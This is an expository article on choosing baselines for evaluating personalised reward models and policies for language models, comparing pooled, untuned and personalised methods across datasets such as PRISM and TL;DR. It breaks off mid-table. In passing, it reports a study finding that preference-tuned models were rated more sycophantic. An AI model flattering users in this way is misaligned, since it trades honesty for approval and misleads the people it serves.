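# Choosing baselines for evaluating personalised alignment and preference adaptation

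## What a comparison must show when a system adapts to its user

Personalised alignment means adapting an AI system, usually a large language model, to the preferences of each user. A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. After training it on written material, developers tune it further so that its replies suit people's preferences, normally those of people in general. But one user may want a long technical answer where another wants two plain sentences, and a model tuned on the judgements of both has to compromise between them.

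An adaptation method changes a system's outputs or scores according to data about one user. Papers that introduce such methods usually report a win over a baseline, the reference system used for comparison. The baseline might be the model as its developers released it, a model trained on everybody's preferences at once, or a model whose prompt contains a few of the user's past choices. Even a large win over the released model may not be evidence that the data about the user helped.

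### Preference pairs, rewards and policies

Developers usually start with preference pairs. A person sees a prompt $x$ and two responses and picks one, and the record holds the prompt, the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$. Developers use many such records to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses that people prefer.

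The standard link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write it for language models as

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))\big)}$$

where $r$ is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising $\log(1+\exp(r(x,y_r)-r(x,y_c)))$ summed over all pairs. Only differences between rewards enter the formula. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, point out a nuisance that follows: choices between two options carry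 little information about the scale of the rewards, so when each user has a separate reward function the scales can drift apart and upset any later training that uses them together.

The Bradley-Terry model has no variable for the user who made the choice. Suppose one user prefers a formal reply to a prompt and another prefers a casual one. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that a single reward function fits both choices best by giving the two replies about the same reward, which satisfies neither user. If three users prefer the formal reply and one prefers the casual reply, the best-fitting probability that a user prefers the formal reply is 75%, so the model's prediction is always wrong for the fourth user. The model allows for noise in people's answers, and it treats real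 disagreement between users as noise too.

The obvious fix is to make the reward depend on the user as well. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a personalised reward $r(x,y,u)$, which measures how well response $y$ to input $x$ suits user $u$. This replaces $r(x,y)$ in the Bradley-Terry formula, which is otherwise unchanged. Methods differ in how they represent $u$, for example as an identifier or as a vector computed from the user's earlier choices.

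A reward model scores text, and a policy writes it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to tune language models, developers first fit a reward model to preference pairs and then train the policy to produce responses that score well. The ideal policy for user $u$ has the highest expected $r(x,y,u)$ over the inputs that the user sends. Two simpler methods each skip a step. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N candidate responses and the reward model picks one, so the policy needs no further training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. A population-level model is a single reward model or policy that is trained on the pooled data of all users and treats every user alike. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) similarly expresses the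 target of ordinary alignment as the average over users of the distribution of responses that each would prefer.

Reward models and policies need different tests. For a reward model, researchers hold back some of the user's preference pairs and measure how often the model scores the chosen response higher. This share is the reward accuracy. Policy accuracy is the same share, computed with the score that steers generation. A policy, however, writes new text, and the people who gave the preferences in an existing dataset are no longer available to judge it, as Bose and colleagues observe. Researchers therefore use another language model as the judge and report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge picks one system's output over the other's. The judge may also have been trained on pooled preferences. Most of the accuracies below are reward accuracies, which are easier to interpret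 but are measured before the system has written anything.

### Examples to adapt on and examples to test on

An adaptation method needs data about the user, and the test needs data about the same user that the method has not seen. Lee and colleagues therefore divide each user's pairs into a reference set for inferring the preferences and a target set for measuring accuracy. Otherwise a method could score well by remembering answers. If the data are dated, order matters too. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) train on a past item from a user's history together with retrieved context, which they take only from earlier items.

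A second division is between seen and unseen users. Only seen users contributed data to the shared part of the method during training. The method has to adapt to unseen users from a handful of examples, much as a deployed system does with a new customer. "Few-shot adaptation to new users" can refer to quite different amounts of data. In Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM, a dataset of conversations between crowdworkers and language models, an unseen user has on average 9.6 pairs for adaptation and 9.1 for testing. Their version of Reddit TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, has only 20 unseen users, but each has 50 pairs for adaptation and more than 1,100 for testing.

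For a new user with no examples, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *PAL* starting with the average of the seen users' weights. At that point, the personalised system treats all new users alike.

### The methods and datasets that recur

Adaptation methods differ in how much of the model is specific to each user. In OPPU (One PEFT Per User), Tan and colleagues give each user an adapter, a small set of extra weights (typically under 1% of the model's total) that they train on that user's history and plug into a shared model. Variational preference learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, uses one reward model for everybody. An encoder infers a probability distribution over a latent vector from a few of the user's choices, then passes a vector from that distribution to the reward model as an extra input.

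PAL describes a user as a mixture of a few prototypes that all users share, so that a newcomer needs only a short list of mixture weights. LoRe and PReF, the latter from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), build the reward itself as a mixture,

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u^{\top}\phi(x,y)$$

in which $\phi$ returns several basis rewards, common to all users, and $w_u$ holds the user's weights on them. For a new user the method leaves $\phi$ alone and fits $w_u$ to the available pairs. The families overlap, and Bose and colleagues show that one of PAL's two versions is a special case of this formula. Variational reward factorisation (VRF), the method of Lee and colleagues, also keeps the formula but represents the user by a distribution, wider when the evidence is thin.

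Group preference optimisation (GPO), from *Group Preference Optimization* (2023), adapts a language model to groups. It trains a separate preference model on many groups to predict a group's remaining preferences from a few examples, and uses those predictions to steer the language model. Personalised DPO, from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), trains a light user model jointly with the language model, so the policy itself depends on the user.

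Five datasets come up again and again, and they differ most in where the labels come from.

| Dataset | What it contains | Who made the labels | Real users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | Pairs of machine-written summaries of Reddit posts | Human annotators with individual identifiers; in one variant, a rule about length | Yes, but not in the variant |
| PRISM | Conversations with language models, several responses to score at each step | Crowdworkers | Yes |
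| P-SOUPS | Pairs of responses with stated preferences about style | A language model that plays the user | No |
| PersonalLLM | 10,402 prompts with eight responses each | Weighted mixtures of ten reward models | No |
| LaMP | Personal histories such as papers, product ratings, film tags and tweets | Mostly the users' own records, with no preference pairs | Yes |

P-SOUPS comes from Jang and colleagues' work on "personalized soups". *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) classes that work with persona prompting, in which researchers describe a person to a language model and ask which response that person would prefer. Zollo and colleagues distrust this approach because the simulated people agree too much. With personas from a large public collection, one response won a majority of the votes on close to 90% of prompts, compared with only about half for their own mixtures of reward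 models. They offer the mixtures as a demanding simulation, without claiming that they depict human behaviour faithfully. The simulated users in *PersonalLLM* are also weighted sums of reward functions by construction, which is the form that LoRe and PReF assume.

The labels can affect the measured benefit of personalisation more than the method does. Chen and colleagues used a variant of TL;DR in which summary length decides the label: a majority group always prefers the longer summary and a minority always prefers the shorter. PAL reached 92.8% accuracy on seen users, 34 points above the 58.9% of a single DPO model for everyone. Lee and colleagues later ran PAL on the human choices in TL;DR, where it scored 61.7% on seen users against 61.5% for one pooled reward model. The two experiments used different underlying models, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but that difference is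 unlikely to explain a drop from 34 points to 0.2. When two groups follow opposite rules, a pooled model can only fit the majority, whereas human annotators agree on a good deal and are inconsistent about the rest. Chen and colleagues also warn that datasets collected under strict rubrics may contain little diversity of taste, because the annotators apply the rubric.

### What the gain is made of

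"Personalisation helps" is a claim about a difference, and the claim changes with the system on the other side of the subtraction. Write $A$ for accuracy. The total gain of a new method over an untuned model, one used as released and with no data about the user, splits as follows:

$$A_{\text{new}}-A_{\text{untuned}} = (A_{\text{pop}}-A_{\text{untuned}})+(A_{\text{any}}-A_{\text{pop}})+(A_{\text{own}}-A_{\text{any}})+(A_{\text{new}}-A_{\text{own}})$$

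The first bracket is the effect of training on the task. A population-level model learns what most people like in a summary or a chat reply, and nothing about the individual. The second is the effect of having any examples in the prompt, even a stranger's, since examples show the format and the kind of choice the task calls for. The third is what this user's examples add beyond a stranger's. The last is what the new method adds beyond placing the user's examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). Papers often report the sum of all four, but the third bracket is the relevant one for judging whether data about the user are useful, and the last is the relevant one for deciding whether to build the new method.

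In an invented example, four systems predict the same users' choices on the same held-out pairs. The few-shot system is the population-level model with each user's examples in its prompt.

| System (all figures invented) | Accuracy | Step from the row above | New method's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 58% | – | 11 points |
| Population-level model | 66% | 8 points | 3 points |
| Few-shot prompting | 68% | 2 points | 1 point |
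| New adaptation method | 69% | 1 point | – |

A paper could correctly report the last system's gain as 11 points, 3 points or 1 point, depending on the baseline. Eight of the 11 points come from the population-level model, which cannot distinguish one user from another. The table also lacks a baseline that prompts this model with a stranger's examples. Without it, the 2-point gain from few-shot prompting combines the effect of having any examples with the effect of having the user's own. If a stranger's examples brought the population-level model to 67%, only 1 of those 2 points would be due to the examples being the user's own.

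Published results can show a similar pattern. On PRISM, averaged over seen and unseen users, Lee and colleagues report 54.8% for the untuned model, 60.1% for the pooled Bradley-Terry model and 61.8% for VRF. VRF leads the untuned model by 7.0 points, the pooled model by 1.7, and PAL, the best competing personalised method at 60.8%, by 1.0. Pooled training accounts for about three quarters of the 7.0-point lead. The comparison does not include few-shot prompting, so it does not show how much a plain prompt with the same examples would have achieved.

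In their LaMP experiment, Tan and colleagues trained the shared model on the task with other users' data before giving anyone an adapter, and they used that trained model as their non-personalised baseline. The gain they report for an adapter therefore leaves out most of what a model learns from the task in general. Comparing their method, OPPU, with the model as released would presumably have shown a larger gain, but one that combined the effects of personalisation and general task training.

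The steps of such a ladder always add up to the total because the middle terms cancel, but the size of each step depends on the order in which ingredients are added, because ingredients overlap. In the film-tagging task of Tan and colleagues, the shared model without personal data was right 47.8% of the time. Adding one retrieved item from the user's history to the prompt, with a shared model trained to read such items, raised this to 58.7%. Adding a personal adapter instead, without retrieval, raised it to 60.0%. These separate gains of 10.9 and 12.2 points sum to 23.1, but a system with both scored 62.6%, a gain of 14.8. The adapter therefore adds 12.2 points if it comes first and 3.9 if it comes after retrieval. Both draw on the same history, so much of the information that the second could add is already in use.

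Adjacent rungs may also differ in more than one way. "Few-shot prompting" may mean prompting the population-level model, as in the invented table, or prompting the untuned one. In the second case, the step up from the population-level model removes the task training and adds the user's examples, so the change in accuracy, which can be negative, doesn't isolate the effect of either. A new method may also start from a stronger underlying model than its baseline, and the last bracket then includes that advantage. Even when two rungs differ in only one way, the importance of a one-point gain depends on how much improvement was possible. People do not always repeat their own choices, which limits how accurate personalisation can be, so one point may be most of the gain available over a good population-level model.

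## Untuned models and fixed predictors

For tasks that involve writing text, the simplest baseline is the untuned model. "Untuned" is relative, because Meta has already tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a common starting point, on people's general preferences. For predicting choices, the equivalent is an off-the-shelf reward model, which somebody else trained to score responses for general quality. Fixed predictors are even simpler, since they are rules that return an answer without reading the text. They need almost no compute, and some are surprisingly hard to beat.

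| Baseline | What it uses | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | The request | Whether adaptation improves the output at all, or damages it |
| Off-the-shelf reward model | The request and the responses | How far general quality predicts the user's choices |
| Commonest label | Label counts over all users | Skewed labels |
| Longer response | Length | Labels that follow length |
| The user's own commonest label or average rating | One user's past labels | Habits of answering that have nothing to do with the item |

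### Rules that never read the text

If 70% of the labels in a test set are "not ironic", a program that always outputs "not ironic" is right 70% of the time, and a model with 72% accuracy is only slightly better. Ratings have the same problem, but preference pairs mostly avoid it because researchers can shuffle the two responses, so that always choosing the first one scores about 50%.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task that included a competition to predict which label each annotator gave. The organisers entered a rule that always returned the most common label in the training data, and it finished fifth of 11 entries. On the irony data, where 506 annotators judged replies in nine languages, the rule was wrong 31.6% of the time and the winning system 28.9%. No other team did significantly better than the rule, including one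 that put ten of each annotator's past labels into a language model's prompt. On the paraphrase data, where four annotators scored pairs of questions from −5 to 5, the rule barely improved on random guessing, with a normalised error of 0.362 against 0.367, while the best system's error was 0.080.

Always predicting the most common label is a much stronger baseline when that label is calculated separately for each user. Suppose half the annotators call 80% of comments offensive and the other half call 20% offensive. Predicting the most common label overall is right 50% of the time, while predicting each annotator's own most common label is right 80% of the time. A personalised model with 78% accuracy would beat the overall baseline by 28 points but trail the per-user baseline by 2. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports a similar result using a language model that imitates individual evaluators from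 examples of their judgements. The imitations beat the overall baseline but only roughly matched the per-user one.

For ratings, the equivalent baseline is the user's average past score, which *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) uses. *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (2025) compares language models with such averages in four shopping domains and finds that the averages match or beat the models on the usual error measures. In contrast, *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that most families of algorithms outperform the averages, although an average beats everything else on some datasets. The strongest average in that study is often the item's mean score from other annotators, which is unavailable for a reply that nobody has rated yet.

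A method that learns a user's average rating has learned something real about the user, but the average does not help it choose a response. If a harsh rater takes one point off everything, both candidates lose the point and the difference between them stays the same. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only that difference. The shopping study therefore subtracts each user's average before testing for personalisation.

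With preference pairs, the main fixed rule to worry about is "always choose the longer response". *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) reports that the scores of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model correlate strongly with response length. The rule can still fail, as in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), where the language model that supplies the preferences picks the longer answer in only 44% to 52% of comparisons. However, a figure near 50% may hide users with opposite tastes. The preference pairs in *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) show almost no length difference overall, but lean clearly towards longer answers for one simulated user, an AI professor.

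So the length rule also needs a per-user version, which predicts that a user will prefer the longer or shorter response based on which they chose in past pairs. On the length-labelled variant of TL;DR, where PAL scored 92.8%, this version would score 100% by construction after one example from each user.

### What a win over the released model contains

Chen, Ni and colleagues (*Heirloom*, 2026) split such a win into two parts. They used the LaMP task in which a model picks one of 15 tags for a film as a particular user would. They first trained an adapter on 1,013 films that 30 other people had tagged, then continued training it on the history of each of 19 users.

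| Base model | As released | Trained on other people's tags | Then on the user's own tags | Share of the gain due to other people's tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 19.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 34.3% | 46.7% | 61.2% | 46% |
| Phi-4-mini | 26.3% | 43.3% | 57.2% | 55% |

About half of the gain comes from data about other people. Malformed answers cannot explain it, because the test takes whichever of the 15 tags the model assigns the highest probability. Presumably the released models had not learned how people in this dataset use the tags. In tests where a model must write its answer freely, learning the expected format would add to the gain. The untuned scores are also low enough that always predicting the same tag could beat them. The researchers excluded one user with 3,190 films, 37% of them under a single tag. Always predicting that tag would score 37% for this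 user, more than any of the three released models averaged on the others.

Conversations with real people show a similar split. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later. Each of them talked to four systems without knowing which was which: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as released, the same model after DPO on everybody's PRISM preferences, the same model after personalised DPO, and a model with a description of the participant in its prompt. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the personalised model 5.78 points above the released one, and the model tuned on pooled preferences 4.33 points above it. Tuning on pooled preferences, with no adaptation to the individual, therefore produced three quarters of the apparent benefit of personalisation.

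Some of what the tuned models learned is visible in their replies. Their opening replies averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the released model, and the odds that a participant chose a reply rose by a factor of 1.57 with each additional 100 characters. An automatic grader also rated the tuned models as more sycophantic and more inclined to act as a friend. Participants broadly shared these tastes. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant lead over the released one, so length did not fully explain its advantage. But researchers who used the released model as their only baseline could have credited all 5.78 points to personalisation. Even a near-total win rate over zero-shot output, the text that a model writes without examples in its prompt, would not show how much of the gain came from personalisation.

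### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct measurement of how well a reward model can predict an individual's preferences without any information about that individual. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, on arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that pairs each question with the asker's earlier posts and a rubric listing about five aspects the asker wants an answer to cover.

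To make each preference pair, the researchers prompted Google's Gemini 3 Flash twice with the question, the ten most relevant earlier posts and the rubric, asking for an answer of at most 100 words. For the chosen answer, the prompt described the rubric's aspects as what the user expects. For the rejected answer, it described the same aspects as what the user does not expect and told the model to avoid them. Five annotators then rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers regenerated those that drew complaints. On coverage of the rubric, the chosen answers averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 across the three domains, and the rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49.

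Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the pairs differ in personal fit and not in general quality is only roughly right, because the rejected answers also scored lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness in every domain, by 0.27 to 0.67 points. In the paper's example pair, a user who is bored with a PhD asks whether to tell the supervisor. The rubric includes communication with the supervisor, which the rejected answer had to avoid, so it gives advice about the research topic and never answers the question. Most people would prefer the chosen answer without having read any of the user's posts. The researchers acknowledge this kind of overlap between personal fit and general quality, and use it to explain why models with no user data do better than chance.

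Of the 17 untuned reward models tested, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 72.4% on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. It may have had an advantage because it also wrote the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, two other frontier models of early 2026, scored between 65% and 74%. InternLM2-7B, a far smaller reward model, scored about the same, between 66% and 75%. The 20-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 scored lower than the 7B version in all three domains, so the largest untuned model is not always the strongest baseline.

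Gemini 3 Flash reached 98% to 99% with the true rubric in its prompt. This confirms that the labels are consistent, but not that anyone could work out the rubric from a user's earlier posts. Simply adding those posts to the input made the off-the-shelf reward models worse.

The researchers also trained five reward models for personalisation on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The five include SynthesizeMe, which describes a user as a written persona, and a Bradley-Terry model that can take such a description as an extra input. Skywork-Reward-V2, an off-the-shelf reward model, is the fairest untuned baseline because it has versions built on the same two Llama models. The accuracies below are plain averages over the three domains.

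| Reward model | Llama 3.2 3B, without / with profile | Llama 3.1 8B, without / with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, off the shelf | 66.8% / – | 68.5% / – |
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4% / 68.5% | 59.2% / 61.1% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% / 67.1% | 60.2% / 59.9% |
| GPO | 64.0% / 66.1% | 64.3% / 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% / 56.3% | 64.2% / 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% / 52.7% | 49.9% / 55.3% |

On the 8B model, none of the five catches up with Skywork, even with the profile. On the 3B model, Bradley-Terry and SynthesizeMe beat it by 3.6 and 2.5 points, but both lose accuracy when they receive the profile, so the profile cannot be the source of their lead. (The paper's appendix complicates this a little: these two apparently received some user context in both conditions, and "without profile" means only that the persona summary was missing.)

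Simple classifiers that use only style are a still weaker baseline, yet they do well here. Ma and colleagues trained them to tell chosen from rejected answers using either the frequencies of words like "the" and "of" or five measures such as length and punctuation density, and they reached 61% to 65% accuracy. Ma and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, and add that paraphrasing every answer changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points. Yet three of the five personalised models on the 8B backbone average about 61% or less. The comparison is loose because the classifiers, unlike the reward models, were trained on the benchmark's own answers, but it would be hard to call those three models personalised on this evidence.

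### Small adapted models against strong untuned ones

The models in the table differ in more than personalisation, so their scores can't show that personalisation itself fails. Skywork shares a backbone with the personalised models but was trained on different preference data, and VPL and PAL kept the backbone frozen. The benchmark also has only one question per user and no record of past choices, which both methods are designed to use. The researchers therefore replaced PAL's individual weights with a small network that predicts them from the user's five most recent posts, and gave VPL a written profile instead of preference pairs. Gemini 3 Flash also differs from the personalised models in size.

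Whether to compare a small adapted model with a strong untuned one depends on the claim being tested. A developer choosing which model to deploy needs this comparison, because there is little reason to collect user data if an ordinary reward model predicts people's choices better without it. A developer whose model must run on a phone, however, may not be able to use the stronger model. The comparison is almost no evidence for or against the claim that user data improved the predictions. A small model can benefit greatly from its user's history and still lose to a frontier model, or it can win because it was well trained, without using the history at all. Testing that claim requires a baseline that is the same model with the same training, but without the user's data.

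### Why the untuned baseline should stay

Beating the released model is weak evidence of personalisation, but comparing against it shows whether personalisation does harm. In PRISM-X, participants chose the system with a description of them in its prompt as their favourite after the opening reply in 17.7% of trials, against 22.0% for the released model. After full conversations, they rated the prompted system 3.61 points lower than the released model, even though the prompted system was a 70B model for about half of them. Much of the penalty seems to come from its shorter replies, which averaged 262 characters. Comparing only the personalised systems would have shown that tuning beats prompting, but not that this kind of prompting was worse than leaving the released model unchanged.

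Ma and colleagues report a similar case in an experiment they ran for another purpose. They tuned a small language model by reinforcement learning against each of six off-the-shelf reward models and measured how well its answers covered the users' rubrics. On arts questions, four of the six tuned models did worse than the original model, with one scoring 0.007 against the original's 0.123. A ranking of only the tuned models would not have shown this decline. The training did not penalise drift from the original model, which may partly explain the lower scores.

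The released model is also what a user would have if nobody had built the method. A model that developers trained with user histories and then tested without them is no substitute, because the missing input may itself cause errors. In PRISM-X, participants made hypothetical bids for a weekly subscription. Compared with bids for the released model, bids were $0.43 higher for the personalised model, $0.33 higher for the model tuned on pooled preferences, and $0.22 lower for the prompted model. Once a provider can offer the pooled model to everyone, adapting it to each user is therefore worth another $0.10 a week.

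## One model trained for everyone

A population-level model learns the task from the same people as a personalised method does. If it is a good model, comparing the personalised method with it gives a much closer measure of the value of knowing the user than comparing with the released model does.

### Building the pooled model

Researchers build a population-level reward model by pooling every user's preference pairs, dropping the user identifiers and minimising the Bradley-Terry loss. They need not train a whole network. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a new scoring function on embeddings, the vectors an existing reward model uses to represent a prompt and a response. Most of the personalised methods in its comparison use the same embeddings, so a better underlying model cannot be mistaken for better personalisation. To train a policy, developers either run DPO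 on the pooled pairs or optimise the language model against the population-level reward model.

How a population-level model is fitted matters more than one might expect. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) evaluates several such models on the same Skywork embeddings of PRISM and of Community Alignment, a collection of preferences from 15,000 people in five countries. Each model is a single direction in the embedding space, and a response scores higher the further it lies along that direction.

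| Direction used for every user | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork's own, untuned | 59.0% | 63.6% |
| Average difference between chosen and rejected responses | 59.1% | 63.8% |
| Logistic fit to the training pairs | 57.6% | 64.9% |
| Shared direction from the researchers' own method | 63.3% | 70.5% |

None of the four uses information about the individual, yet the last beats the plain logistic fit by more than five points on both datasets. Regularisation presumably explains much of this, because the embeddings have 4,096 dimensions and an unregularised fit picks up noise in the training pairs. A personalised method could therefore beat the plain logistic fit by five points without learning anything about individual users.

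A model trained for "everyone" also represents only the people in its training data. The shared direction learned from PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, below the 63.6% scored by Skywork without tuning. Baselines with the same name can differ widely even on nominally the same dataset. Lee and colleagues report 60.1% for a pooled Bradley-Terry model on their version of PRISM, while Cai and colleagues report 64.4% on theirs. That 4.3-point difference is larger than the gain over the pooled model that either paper reports for its own method.

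Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give each user. A plain sum of the loss over pairs weights users in proportion to their data, as Eldagla and colleagues note. Suppose seven light users with 10 pairs each always prefer style A, and three heavy users with 50 pairs each always prefer style B. B wins 150 of the 220 pairs, so the pooled model predicts B for everyone. If the researchers then average accuracy over users, as Cai and colleagues do, this baseline scores 30%. Dividing each user's loss by that user's number of pairs weights users equally, so the model predicts A and scores 70%. A personalised method with 65% accuracy would beat the first baseline by 35 points and lose to the second by 5. Similarly, if a few prompts have far more raters than the rest, weighting by item stops those prompts from dominating the fit.

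### What one model can reach

Suppose a share $p$ of users prefers response A to response B on some prompt, and let $d$ be the reward of A minus the reward of B. Averaged over users, the Bradley-Terry loss and its slope are

$$L(d)=-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log(1-\sigma(d)),\qquad L'(d)=\sigma(d)-p$$

where $\sigma(d)=1/(1+e^{-d})$ is the predicted probability that a user picks A. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, so with enough data the prediction tends to $p$ and the reward gap to $\log(p/(1-p))$. For $p=0.7$ the gap is about 0.85. The model gives A the higher reward, which is right for 70% of users and wrong for the other 30%, however much data it receives. In general, its accuracy on the item is $\max(p,1-p)$, and the average of this quantity over all items is the most that any model without user information can score.

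The prediction of 70% is correct for the population as a whole. How much a personalised method could add depends on the source of the disagreement.

| Source of the 30% | Pooled model's accuracy | Best personalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed camps of users | 100% for one camp, 0% for the other | 100% |
| Each user dissents on a different 30% of items | 70% for every user | 100% |
| Each user answers inconsistently | 70% for every user | 70% |

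The pooled model averages 70% in all three cases, so its accuracy alone doesn't reveal the room for personalisation.

A population-level policy can be more one-sided than its users. Developers usually penalise drift from the starting model, and the ideal policy under such a penalty is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The shift therefore depends on both the learned reward and the starting model, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also points out. If the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, then with $p=0.7$ and $\beta=1$ the tuned policy writes A 70% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$ it writes A 99.98% of the time, and the users who prefer B practically never see it.

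With three or more responses, a pooled reward may not reach the ceiling. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to data that mix different people's preferences ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response has a high Borda count if, on average, it often beats the alternatives, even if a majority prefers another response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* adds that the rule favours compromise responses, to which no group strongly objects, over polarising ones.

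Suppose six of ten users rank three responses A, B, C and the other four rank them B, C, A. If the training data contain every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, for a total of 1.2. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for a total of 1.4. The pooled reward therefore ranks B first, although six of the ten users prefer A to B, and its accuracy averages 66.7% over the three pairs. If researchers replace each pair's ten votes with the majority's choice before training, the model ranks A first and its average accuracy rises to 73.3%.

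Majority voting gives the stronger baseline here, though a provider might still prefer to serve the compromise. Its drawbacks are that it needs several people to judge the same pair and that it gives a 51-49 split and a 99-1 split the same label. A model that cannot fit every pair may therefore fit a close one instead of a nearly unanimous one.

### Existing methods against the pooled model

Cai and colleagues tested personalised reward models on 1,287 PRISM users with about six conversations each, and on 40 TL;DR annotators with about 3,750 labelled pairs each. Half of the users were seen in training, and the rest were unseen. To imitate scarce feedback on TL;DR, they kept only 100 or 150 training pairs per seen user, and 50 pairs for adapting to each unseen user. They repeated the tests over 20 random splits. The table gives average accuracy over seen and unseen users.

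| Reward model | PRISM | TL;DR, 100 pairs | TL;DR, 150 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1, off the shelf | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 64.4% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| VPL | 64.3% | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| PAL | 61.5% | 64.5% | 66.5% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.4% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, Skywork V1 | 64.9% | 68.8% | 69.3% |
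| Meta Reward Modeling, Skywork V2 | 65.3% | 69.6% | 69.7% |

(PAL's 64.5% may be a misprint, since the paper gives 65.8% for seen and 65.9% for unseen users in that setting.)

On PRISM, none of the existing personalised methods beats the pooled model. On TL;DR, some beat it, but only by 0.2 to 0.5 points, and VPL and PAL still score below it. Cai and colleagues call some of these gains clear, which seems generous because the standard deviations across splits are mostly between 0.5 and 1.3 points. They attribute the difference between the datasets to the amount of feedback per user. That is plausible, but the datasets also have different tasks, and PRISM has about 30 times as many users.

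The paper's own method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), uses LoRe's formula with two basis rewards but learns the users' starting weights in a new way. During training, it takes one gradient step from these weights on a small part of a user's pairs, tests the result on the user's other pairs, and adjusts the starting weights and the basis rewards so that the next such step works better. It also gives extra influence to users whose preferences the model still predicts badly after the step.

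MRM beats the pooled model by 0.5 points on PRISM and by 1.0 and 1.2 on TL;DR when both use Skywork V1 embeddings. When MRM uses Skywork V2 instead, its leads over the V1 pooled model grow to 0.9, 1.8 and 1.6. The headline improvement of around 1.5% over the best baseline and the significance tests are for this V2 version. But the table has no pooled model on V2 embeddings, and V2 off the shelf beats V1 by 0.8 points on PRISM and 1.8 on TL;DR, so part of the larger lead probably comes from the backbone.

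Even the smaller lead may not come entirely from adaptation. MRM gives extra influence to users it predicts badly, which researchers could also do in a pooled model. Without that extra influence, MRM's accuracy on seen PRISM users fell from 64.8% to 64.5%, against 64.3% for the pooled model. Fitting each user's weights independently, without the learned starting point, gave 63.1%, which is below the pooled model.

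### Separating the shared part from the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues built a reward model from which they can remove the personal part after training. Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) takes LoRe's formula and splits the user's weights in two:

$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^{\top}V(\bar w+\delta_u)$$

Here $e(x,y)^{\top}V$ gives the basis rewards, $\bar w$ holds the weights shared by all users, and $\delta_u$ is user $u$'s deviation from them. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero gives a population-level model with the same embeddings, data and training as the personalised model.

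On 200 Community Alignment users, with a median of 225 pairs each, the full model beat the untuned reward model by 3.0 points. Removing all the personal deviations changed its accuracy by 0.07 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.19 between runs. The deviations also showed no benefit without the penalty that keeps them small, or among the 37 users with at least 250 pairs.

They then fitted the shared part on 140 users and adapted it to 60 new ones.

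| Pairs from each new user | Untuned reward model | Shared part only | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% |

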